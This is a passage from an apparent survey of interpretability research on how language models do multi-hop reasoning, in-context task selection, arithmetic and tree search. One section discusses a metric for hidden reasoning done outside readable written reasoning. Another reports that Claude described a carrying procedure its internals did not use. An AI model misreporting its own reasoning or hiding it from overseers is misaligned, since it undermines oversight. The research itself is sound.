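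So the models often had the information they needed but did not use it in time. The success rates come from a lenient test, though, because a 32-layer model offers nearly 500 pairs of layers and a question counted as a success if any one pair worked. Biran and colleagues do not present back-patching as a practical fix, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work. Their evidence on timing also varies between models. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed and at layer 8.9 when it succeeded. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

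Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, argue that layer order cannot be the whole explanation. If models stored facts in random layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if models store some facts more than once.

They also tried to make the model recall the two facts in the right order. They trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, updating only layers 0 to 12 for the first hop and layers 12 to 24 for the second. The model still performed at about chance level when it had to combine the facts without writing out its reasoning. Training it to represent the bridge entity at layer 10 did not help either, because the effect did not generalize to new questions.

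Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity may be in the wrong form. When a model learns that a character called Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find out where Russ's spouse was born, it has to use "Hay" as an input to another lookup, and a vector that works as an output may not work as an input.

### Ruling out a direct association

A model may answer correctly without using the bridge entity. To rule out some shortcuts, Biran and colleagues tested models on each question with parts left out. They discarded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". This filter catches popular answers and strong associations, but it misses cases where the model has memorised the answer to the full question.

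*Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes research by Sohee Yang and colleagues that compared questions with and without shortcuts. Performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when shortcuts were absent. Using Patchscopes, the researchers could find the bridge entity inside the model on questions that required real two-step reasoning, but the model skipped it on questions prone to shortcuts. Removing every shortcut this way is hard because researchers would have to search an enormous amount of training text for places where the first and last entities are already linked.

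Shortcuts can also interfere with model editing. If a model links Dallas directly to Austin, changing what it says about the capital of Texas may not change its answer to the two-step question. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that neurons linking the first and last entities often cause such failures. This may be one reason why edited models answer paraphrases of an edited fact more reliably than questions about its consequences.

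Invented facts avoid the problem, since no existing text can connect them. Balesni and colleagues trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on facts about fictional characters, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training data also included worked examples of two-step questions about other characters. The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

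Llama 3 8B did better under easier conditions. It answered some two-hop questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. In another test, it had to combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, it learned a fictional person's favourite programming language and then had to name that language's creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it was right about 20% of the time, although it knew only about 65% of the real facts. No text had linked the fictional person to the creator, so the model must have combined the two facts rather than recalled a direct association.

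### How the ability develops in training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch so that they could control every fact in the training data. Their main experiment used an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The 8-layer model was trained on all 40,000 facts individually and on many two-hop combinations of 95% of them. The other 5% never appeared in a combination.

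After about 14,000 steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but got no more than 9.2% of new combinations right. Wang and colleagues kept training it for roughly 50 times as long, and its accuracy on new combinations of the familiar 95% of facts rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

After grokking, the model did answer in stages. By layer 5, the lower layers had retrieved the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The upper layers then combined it with the second relation to retrieve the answer. Before grokking, the bridge entity was already present at layer 5 but had little effect on the answer. The model had probably memorised most combinations whole.

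Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution has to store. Their training set had about 274,000 combinations, or 7.2 for each individual fact used in them. Memorising all the facts and combinations means storing more than 300,000 items. A two-step circuit needs at most 80,000, with one copy of each fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which eventually favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, the model generalised sooner when the ratio of combinations to individual facts was higher, while a larger dataset with the same ratio made no difference.

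The upper layers store a second copy only of the facts that appeared as a second hop in training. Without that copy, the model never learned to combine the remaining 5% of facts with each other, even after 2 million steps.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) separates learning into three phases. The model first memorises its training data, then learns to handle new combinations of facts it has seen in other combinations. In the third phase, it can also use a first fact that it has only seen alone, but it never learns to do this with the second fact.

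Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same imbalance and looked for its cause. In a two-hop question, they replaced the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. This is like taking "Texas" from a sentence about Houston and using it in the question about Dallas. Early in training, the swap usually ruined the answer. Later it stopped doing so, as accuracy on new combinations rose. The model had developed a consistent representation of each entity across facts.

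This consistency is not enough for the second hop. When the model recalls a single fact, the answer is already present at layer 5, and a simple linear map predicts the final vector from the layer 5 vector almost perfectly. The upper layers only have to pass the answer on, so they are not trained to use that fact in a lookup that starts from an internal vector.

The same imbalance may explain the results from Llama 3 8B. The model could combine an invented first fact with a real second one, which it had probably already used as a second step during its original training. When both facts were invented, it had no such practice with the second. Balesni and colleagues did not explain the difference, and this explanation still needs testing inside a large model.

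Grokking itself may not be essential. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers. It reports that models follow the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking. Some models grokked without using a two-step circuit, and others formed the circuit without grokking.

Ordinary text may also provide too little practice. A study cited by Pan and colleagues found that it often contains too few combined facts to trigger the change, and that adding artificial ones can help. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models after general training with a simple question about a person's birth year, which had to be found through another person born in the same year. Most models scored close to chance. Only those with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared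 when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

### Repairing the second step

Pan and colleagues describe two ways to repair existing models, each based on a different explanation of why the models fail. One, CREME (Li and colleagues, 2024), edits selected attention modules to correct cases where a model fails to produce or use the intermediate result. The edits improved performance on other two-hop questions and had little effect on unrelated answers.

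Yu and colleagues (2025) found that errors often occur when the bridge entity is too prominent in the high layers and outweighs the final answer. For example, the model might answer "Texas" instead of "Austin". They introduced back attention, which lets lower layers read information from higher layers at other positions. If the model identifies Texas late, the layers that hold facts about Texas can then still use it. Back attention substantially improved accuracy.

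Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to their small transformers. In the first, they trained only the upper layers, giving them the missing facts as internal vectors instead of words. This greatly improved performance on the combinations that had always failed, but it required an extra stage of training. In the second, they used a looped architecture, where the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the output of the bottom layers passes through the same weights again. A single copy of a fact can then serve as either the first or the second hop. The looped model succeeded on every type of combination.

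### How many steps fit into one pass?

Each step that depends on the previous one uses some of a model's layers, so a model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of these steps before it answers. Pan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that such a model cannot solve problems that require more sequential steps as the input grows. A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each new word starts another pass through the layers.

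Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the limit into a measure that companies could report for their models. It builds on a definition from Google DeepMind researchers, who measure the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something people can read, such as written reasoning. This length is a property of the architecture, so it shows how much hidden sequential reasoning a model could do rather than how much it does.

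Training may limit this kind of reasoning more than depth does. According to another study that Pan and colleagues cite, the amount of data a model needs to learn it grows exponentially with the number of hops, although starting with easier examples reduces that amount considerably.

Models may also handle longer chains in a less orderly way. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops. The bridge entity appeared before the answer in two-hop questions, as the staged account predicts, but the order could reverse in four-hop questions. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer first appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related entities at once, including the answer, and that later attention layers select among them.

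This is a problem for a strict version of the staged account, but it does not show that the model has finished reasoning by layer 4. An entity can be readable from a vector before anything in the model's computation favors it over other entities. The figures also come only from questions that the model answered correctly, and for long chains, many of these may have answers that are easy to guess from the subject.

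### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

The early failure rates are now out of date. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, tested models on questions that chain loosely related facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. A model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, and guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

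| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. The Gemini result is less certain than the others because users cannot turn off that model's written reasoning. The author counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the result.

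For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the author added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question as meaningless filler. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Filler gives a model more positions to compute at but no more layers, so depth cannot be the only limit on these models. Retrieving the facts also seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts, and repeated both the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

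In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reported another large improvement. The author wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, telling them to answer immediately. The author estimates that Astra can do four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and that Sol can do two or three.

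One set of prompts shows the effect of adding steps to a question. In the shortest prompt, the model has to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The others replace "Belgrade" with a description of the city, which the model has to identify first.

| Description of the city | Astra | Sol |
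|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the Danube" replaced by the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Ulm" replaced by Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

This was an informal test, but the differences between the models are large, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run. The author suspects that Astra's looped design is responsible, because repeated passes would give it several chances to retrieve facts from the early layers. Zhang and colleagues' small looped model benefited in a similar way. According to the post, OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent in general. Accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right, or whether Astra goes through every step. Replacing Belgrade with another capital inside the model, as Lindsey and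 colleagues did with Texas, would test more directly whether the answer changes to match.

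## How does a model represent which task it has been asked to do?

A prompt such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" names the relations that the model has to look up, but other prompts leave the task unstated. Given "hot: cold; tall: short; fast:", a language model usually continues with "slow", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give antonyms, and then find the antonym of "fast". Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the prompt without any change to its weights.

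If the model identifies the task separately from carrying it out, researchers should be able to copy its internal representation of "give the antonym" from one prompt into another that has no examples. Two groups did this in 2023.

### Moving a task between prompts

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the task in attention heads, since only attention can carry information from the examples to the final token. Their method has four steps:

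1. Run the model on many antonym prompts and average each head's output at the final token. This removes most of what is specific to individual words.
2. Find the heads that matter. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show a consistent task, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how far the right answer's probability rises. Repeat this for many tasks and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
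3. Add up the antonym averages of the selected heads. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
4. Add this vector to the residual stream at the final token of a prompt without examples, such as "fast:", and check whether the model answers "slow".

They used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of Llama 2 70B's 5,120. In GPT-J, these heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals.

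| Model | Layer | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only words that the model gets right when it sees ten examples, so a vector that captured everything would score 100%. They are averages, and scores varied widely between tasks. In GPT-J, the vector scored 83% on capitals, 48% on antonyms and 20% on the past tense.

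The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole residual stream at one layer as the task vector, instead of the output of selected heads. Their prompts look like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To keep "Corn" out of the vector, they replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and saved the vector at the last arrow. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and patched in the saved vector at the same layer.

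Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patched models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they reach with examples. With neither examples nor a task vector, accuracy was 10 to 20%. On antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 74% with the task vector, 80% with examples and 19% with neither. These rates are not directly comparable with those for function vectors, because the two groups used different tasks and scoring methods.

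Hendel and colleagues also showed a model examples of the past tense (go → went) but patched in the vector for "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. From the patched layer on, it relied mainly on the vector, even though it could still attend to the examples.

Several sets of heads may carry the same task information. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads in GPT-J by how far their output on a task differs from their average output on ordinary text. For one language task, only two of the ten heads it selected were also selected by Todd and colleagues' method, but the vectors from its heads worked at least as well.

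### The depth at which these vectors work

Todd and colleagues added function vectors at each layer in turn. The vectors worked best in the early and middle layers, and their effect fell to near zero in the late ones, most sharply in the largest models. Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors also worked best at an intermediate layer. Vectors added late probably have little effect because the layers that would have used them have already run. A similar problem can occur in two-step questions, when the model identifies the bridge entity too late to use it in the second step.

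*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the newer models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Nadaf subtracts the average residual stream for prompts without examples from the average for prompts with them, and adds the resulting vector to new prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the vector for capitals worked best at about layer 6 and the one for antonyms at about layer 11. The logit lens usually could not read answers until layer 22 or later. For the past tense in the chat version of Llama, the vector worked best around layer 14, and the answer became readable around layer 24. The model seems to need many layers to get from the task to the answer.

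In some cases the answer never appeared in the lens output. With the capitals vector, Llama 3.1 8B named the right city 88% of the time, but that city appeared in the lens output in at most 5.6% of cases without the vector and 7.8% with it. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring, which counted the vector as successful if the city appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, but the lens only if the city was among the ten most likely next tokens. At the last layer, the lens output is the model's own next-token prediction, so a correct next token would appear there.

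### Selecting a procedure or carrying it out

A function vector might contain the procedure itself, for example as a fixed shift that turns any word's vector into that of its antonym. Todd and colleagues show that this cannot work. A shift v that turned "big" into "small" would also have to turn "small" into "big":

big + v = small

small + v = big

Together these give 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. Since one vector produces antonyms in both directions, later layers must compute the antonym. The vector's failure in late layers supports the same conclusion, because a shift that already contained the answer would work there too.

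The vector might also work just by making likely answers more probable. When decoded into words, the capitals vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the antonym vector gives "lesser", "negate" and "destroy". Todd and colleagues tested this explanation by building substitute vectors that assign almost the same probability as the originals to every word in the vocabulary. In GPT-J, the substitute for capitals scored 29%, against 83% for the original, which suggests that the original does more than make likely answers more probable. The evidence is weaker for antonyms, where the substitute scored 40% and the original 48%.

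Nadaf found that vectors tend to work better on tasks that a model can already do without examples (correlation 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). This also suggests that the vectors direct the model to an ability it already has.

The most direct evidence comes from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Zhuonan Yang, Jacob Xiaochen Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that some attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represent the task and others produce the answer. The researchers converted each head's output into words. The top words from lexical task heads describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" on antonym prompts. Retrieval heads produce the answer, such as "Tokyo" for the capital of Japan. When the researchers strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and they did so more strongly.

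The same method can change the programming language a model writes in. Strengthening the "Python" heads made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but strengthening them too much made it repeat the word "Python". A signal that amounts to the word "Python" can hardly contain the rules for writing a program, so the model must store those rules elsewhere.

A model can also select the wrong task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin, so the example fits two tasks. Ambiguous prompts like this weakened the heads for "producer" and strengthened those for "country".

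When the task is to name capitals, the selected procedure is presumably factual recall, and the task vector serves as the relation. It promotes capitals in general, much as the relation heads found by Chughtai and colleagues promote countries in general.

A model may have several representations of one task. Zhuonan Yang and colleagues found that instructions ("The antonym of push is") and examples share 73% of their lexical task heads on average. But they cite a 2025 study by Davidson and colleagues, in which function vectors from instructions depended on mostly different heads from those Todd and colleagues found with examples. Activating the lexical task heads restored 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so these heads are often only part of the mechanism.

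A task vector can also set a value that the procedure uses, as well as select the procedure. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes two-layer models trained to infer a number k from examples and add it to a new number. For example, "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," should continue with 6, because k is 4. The task vectors for different values of k lay almost exactly on a line, and moving along the line changed k roughly in proportion. These models learned only this task, and large models may handle it differently.

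### Tasks that no single vector captures

Most of these experiments use tasks that turn one word into another. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) includes harder ones, such as reversing a sequence, removing duplicates and solving maths word problems. The table shows accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | No examples | Eight examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
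|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2% | 71% | 53% | 64% | 72% |
| Uppercase | 0% | 100% | 88% | 51% | 100% |
| Reverse | 0% | 48% | 6% | 6% | 52% |
| Deduplicate | 0% | 38% | 2% | 2% | 28% |
| Maths word problems | 38% | 80% | 41% | 42% | 76% |

The last column is Xiong and colleagues' own method. It starts from an exact description of how examples change the output of an attention head:

u = w·u′ + b

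Here u is the head's output with the examples in the prompt, and u′ is what the output would be if the head did not attend to them. The number w is the share of the head's attention on the rest of the prompt, so w is 0.7 if 30% of the attention goes to the examples. The term b is the examples' contribution to the output. The researchers averaged w and b over several prompts and applied them to new inputs without examples. Because w multiplies u′, the change depends on the input, whereas adding a function vector makes the same change every time.

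The operator also acts on every layer and many positions, which accounts for much of its advantage. In Qwen3 4B, Xiong and colleagues restricted it to the fixed words of the prompt, leaving out the input sequence and the answer. Accuracy stayed at 67% on translation but fell from 39% to 8% on reversal. Reversing a sequence apparently requires guidance from the examples both while the model reads the input and while it writes each part of the answer, which a vector added at one position cannot provide.

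*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples. Xiong and colleagues cite its proof that such vectors, when simply added, can implement only rank-one predictors. A rank-one linear map turns every input into a multiple of the same output, so it is too limited to reverse a sequence.

Whether a vector works also depends on the model. In Qwen3 8B, a function vector reached 57% on removing duplicates, compared with 77% for a prompt with eight examples. Nadaf found that vectors for naming a word's broader category (such as "animal" for "dog") scored 9% in Llama 3.1 8B and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. A vector's failure in one model is therefore weak evidence that no vector can capture the task.

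The operator reproduces the effect of the examples on attention, but the model's own weights still do the rest, so the operator's success does not show that it contains the procedure either. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) similarly argues that experiments with earlier vectors do not by themselves distinguish a fixed task direction from an operation that depends on the input.

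### Instructions with two parts

A prompt can also ask for two tasks in a row, such as finding an antonym and then capitalising it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". If models represent the two parts separately, it should be possible to combine vectors for simpler tasks. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists of countries:

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

With this sum, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% with the function vector for the combined task and 32% with ten examples. The method worked much less well for translating the last word of a list into French, where the equivalent sum scored 6%, compared with 16% for that task's function vector and 45% for ten examples.

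Zhipeng Yang, Junzhuo Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether models handle the parts of a two-part task at different depths. They used 15 such tasks and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt had five examples, such as "fast → Slow", which never showed the intermediate answer.

They first blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. When the block began at a very early layer, the model failed. When it began somewhat later, the model tended to give an intermediate answer such as "slow", and when it began later still, the model gave "Slow". The model had therefore taken the antonym rule from the examples at earlier layers than the capitalisation rule.

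Next, they averaged the residual stream over the two-part prompts and patched it into prompts for one part alone, without examples. They scored the result by how much of the benefit of examples it restored:

Strength = (accuracy with the vector − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

In Llama 3.1 8B, the average over six of the tasks was 0.66. Antonyms and capitals scored 0.88 to 0.98 whether they came first or second. Capitalising a word scored 0.24, and picking the last item of a list scored 0.29 to 0.44. The kind of task seems to matter more than its position, and the vector often represents one part much better than the other.

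Finally, they used the logit lens to track the model's answers across the layers. When the task was to give the name of a capital city in lower case, "Paris" was most prominent in the middle layers, and "paris" overtook it a few layers later.

The researchers found a looser version of this pattern in realistic instructions. They gave 69 requests with several constraints to Qwen2.5 7B and blocked attention to the constraints from different layers onwards. Scores for following the output format rose sharply when the block began between layers 17 and 20, while scores for tone and required content rose more gradually. The separation in the main experiments may therefore be clean partly because the two parts of those tasks are very different.

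These tests show when each rule and each answer appears, but not whether changing "slow" inside the model would change the final answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* includes an experiment that makes this kind of change, using geography puzzles in Gemma 2 27B. After "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", the model should answer "Ottawa". It has to infer the countries and how the two cities in each pair are related, since neither is in the prompt.

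The researchers took the output of two attention heads in layer 24 from a prompt about universities and telephone calling codes and patched it into one about cities and capitals. If the first prompt ended with a university in Switzerland, where the calling code is 41, the model should favour "Bern" after the patch. The capital of that country moved into the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time, usually from a rank in the hundreds or thousands, and came first more than 40% of the time. The two heads thus carry the country separately from what the prompt asks about it, and heads in deeper layers turn the country into a capital or a code.

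The heads that identify the country had more influence when the prompt contained more examples. In the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, which is far less accurate on these puzzles, the same mechanism was weaker and noisier.

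## What procedure does a model follow in arithmetic or logical search?

A task vector can select a procedure, but later layers still have to carry it out. Arithmetic is useful for studying how they do this because each problem has one right answer and several known ways to reach it. To solve "36 + 59 =", a child might add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer, since there are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100. It might also combine partial clues, such as that the answer is odd and near 90.

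Much of the research is about whether models use algorithms or heuristics. An algorithm is a procedure that works for every input of a certain kind, as carrying does for addition. A heuristic is a narrower rule that helps with some inputs and may not determine the answer on its own.

### From the numbers to the answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced how numbers move through GPT-J's 28 layers. They took pairs of questions that differ only in their numbers, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", and copied the output of one MLP or attention layer from the first question into the second. They then measured how far the model moved from the second question's answer, r′, towards the first one's, r:

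Effect = ½ × [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)]

P is a probability before the copying and P* is that probability afterwards. The effect was large in the first MLP at the two numbers, in attention at the final token in layers 11 to 18, and in the MLPs at the final token around layer 20. Attention seems to carry the numbers to the final token, where the MLPs compute the result.

To separate the effect of the numbers from that of the result, Stolfo and colleagues also used pairs of problems with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The same attention layers still mattered most, but the later MLPs at the final token fell from 40.2% to 4.4% of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale). These MLPs therefore carry information about the result. The pattern was similar in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic.

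The same late MLPs had a share of only 4.2% when GPT-J answered factual questions, where early MLPs at the subject mattered most. Their share was also low (8.7%) when the model only had to find a number in the prompt, as in "Paul has 4 apples and 7 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" So they do more in arithmetic than output numbers.

### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied what the late MLPs compute, neuron by neuron, mainly in Llama 3 8B, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Separate attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the final token, and the two numbers do not need to interact before they get there. A probe could read the answer accurately only at the final token, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

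From that layer on, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for the model to do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons fires for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. For example, one neuron fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those numbers. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and pass on information that later neurons can use.

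An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. The researchers then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Removing neurons for several of the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. The researchers call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule adds a little support for the right answer.

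On problems the model got wrong, more of the neurons matched the problem than on those it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. A lack of rules covering a problem therefore does not seem to explain the mistakes.

Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an earlier mechanism that the rules might have replaced. They found none in Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest version they tested that was good at arithmetic. At every stage they examined, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. In the grokking experiments on two-step questions, by contrast, a small model memorised first and changed its method later.

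### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more unified procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and began with how the models represent a single number a. They found that its vector is close to

h(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix that turns these nine values into a full vector. The first value grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. On the circle with T = 10, for example, 6, 36 and 96 are all at the same point, because they share a last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

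A patching experiment tested whether GPT-J uses this structure. Putting the nine-value version into a prompt with a different first number raised the right answer's score by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. These are the angles for 36 + 59, after removing full turns:

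| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The T = 10 circle makes the last digit much easier to get right, because neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on it. They are only 3.6° apart on the T = 100 circle, so a little noise there could turn 95 into 94 or 96. With perfect precision, the T = 100 circle and the rough size of the answer would be enough to determine the answer.

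Researchers had already found this method, called the Clock algorithm, in one-layer transformers trained on a simpler form of addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the final token. MLPs 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show how the MLPs combine the two helices. They suspect the model uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they did not find this calculation there. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. The structure is less complete for some other operations. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the nine-value version had an effect of 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real vector.

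### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph has two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. In it, a feature for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

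The last-digit feature works like one entry in a memorised addition table, but Claude also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. It is active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation ended, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can work out the year from the volume number. In one citation, the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which a memorised answer to "36 + 59" could not explain.

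When the researchers asked Claude how it had found 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no sign of this procedure in the graph.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

None of these studies found that the model memorises whole sums or uses the school method. In Claude, the rough estimate takes the place of carrying by ruling out 85. In the open models, Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both found that attention brings the numbers to the final token, where a small share of MLP neurons does most of the computation.

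Some of the disagreement comes from describing similar neurons in different ways. A neuron that responds to the sum's position on the T = 10 circle would fire for every sum with a certain last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about digits. Similarly, a neuron that responds to position on the T = 100 circle could look like a rule about a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J as combinations of these waves. When they replaced the real inputs with the modelled ones, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

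The model may first build a single representation of the sum, as the Clock account requires, or many rules may separately support the answer. Stolfo and colleagues' results offer some evidence that GPT-J works in two stages. When the answer changed, the MLPs at layers 19 and 20 had the largest effect. When the numbers changed but the answer didn't, the effect was much smaller and peaked in layers 14 to 18, where Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model combines the numbers.

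Claude's last-digit features fit the Clock account less easily. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 responds to 36 + 59 but should not respond to 37 + 58, although both sums equal 95. Adding angles would not require a separate feature for each pair of digits. A table of such features could perform the step that remains unexplained in GPT-J, but the two models may work differently.

Whether a model uses an algorithm or heuristics therefore depends partly on the level of description. A model can follow an orderly procedure overall while individual neurons handle narrow cases imperfectly. The evidence covers only numbers that the open models read as single tokens. Gemma 2 9B instead reads each digit separately, so it must either combine the digits first or add them in some other way.

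### Climbing a tree from the goal

In a search problem, a model must find a sequence of steps as well as an answer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer to find paths in trees. The model had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt listed the links of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal and the starting node at the top. The model had to write the path from the top to the goal, and it did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

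Suppose the path is A → B → C → G, and the model has to choose the step after A. If it worked downwards, it would have to consider every branch. Each node has only one parent, however, so there is only one way up from the goal. The model takes this route:

1. In layer 1, attention copies the start of each link to the position of its end, so the vector at G in the link C → G also contains C. The goal, G, is copied to the final token.
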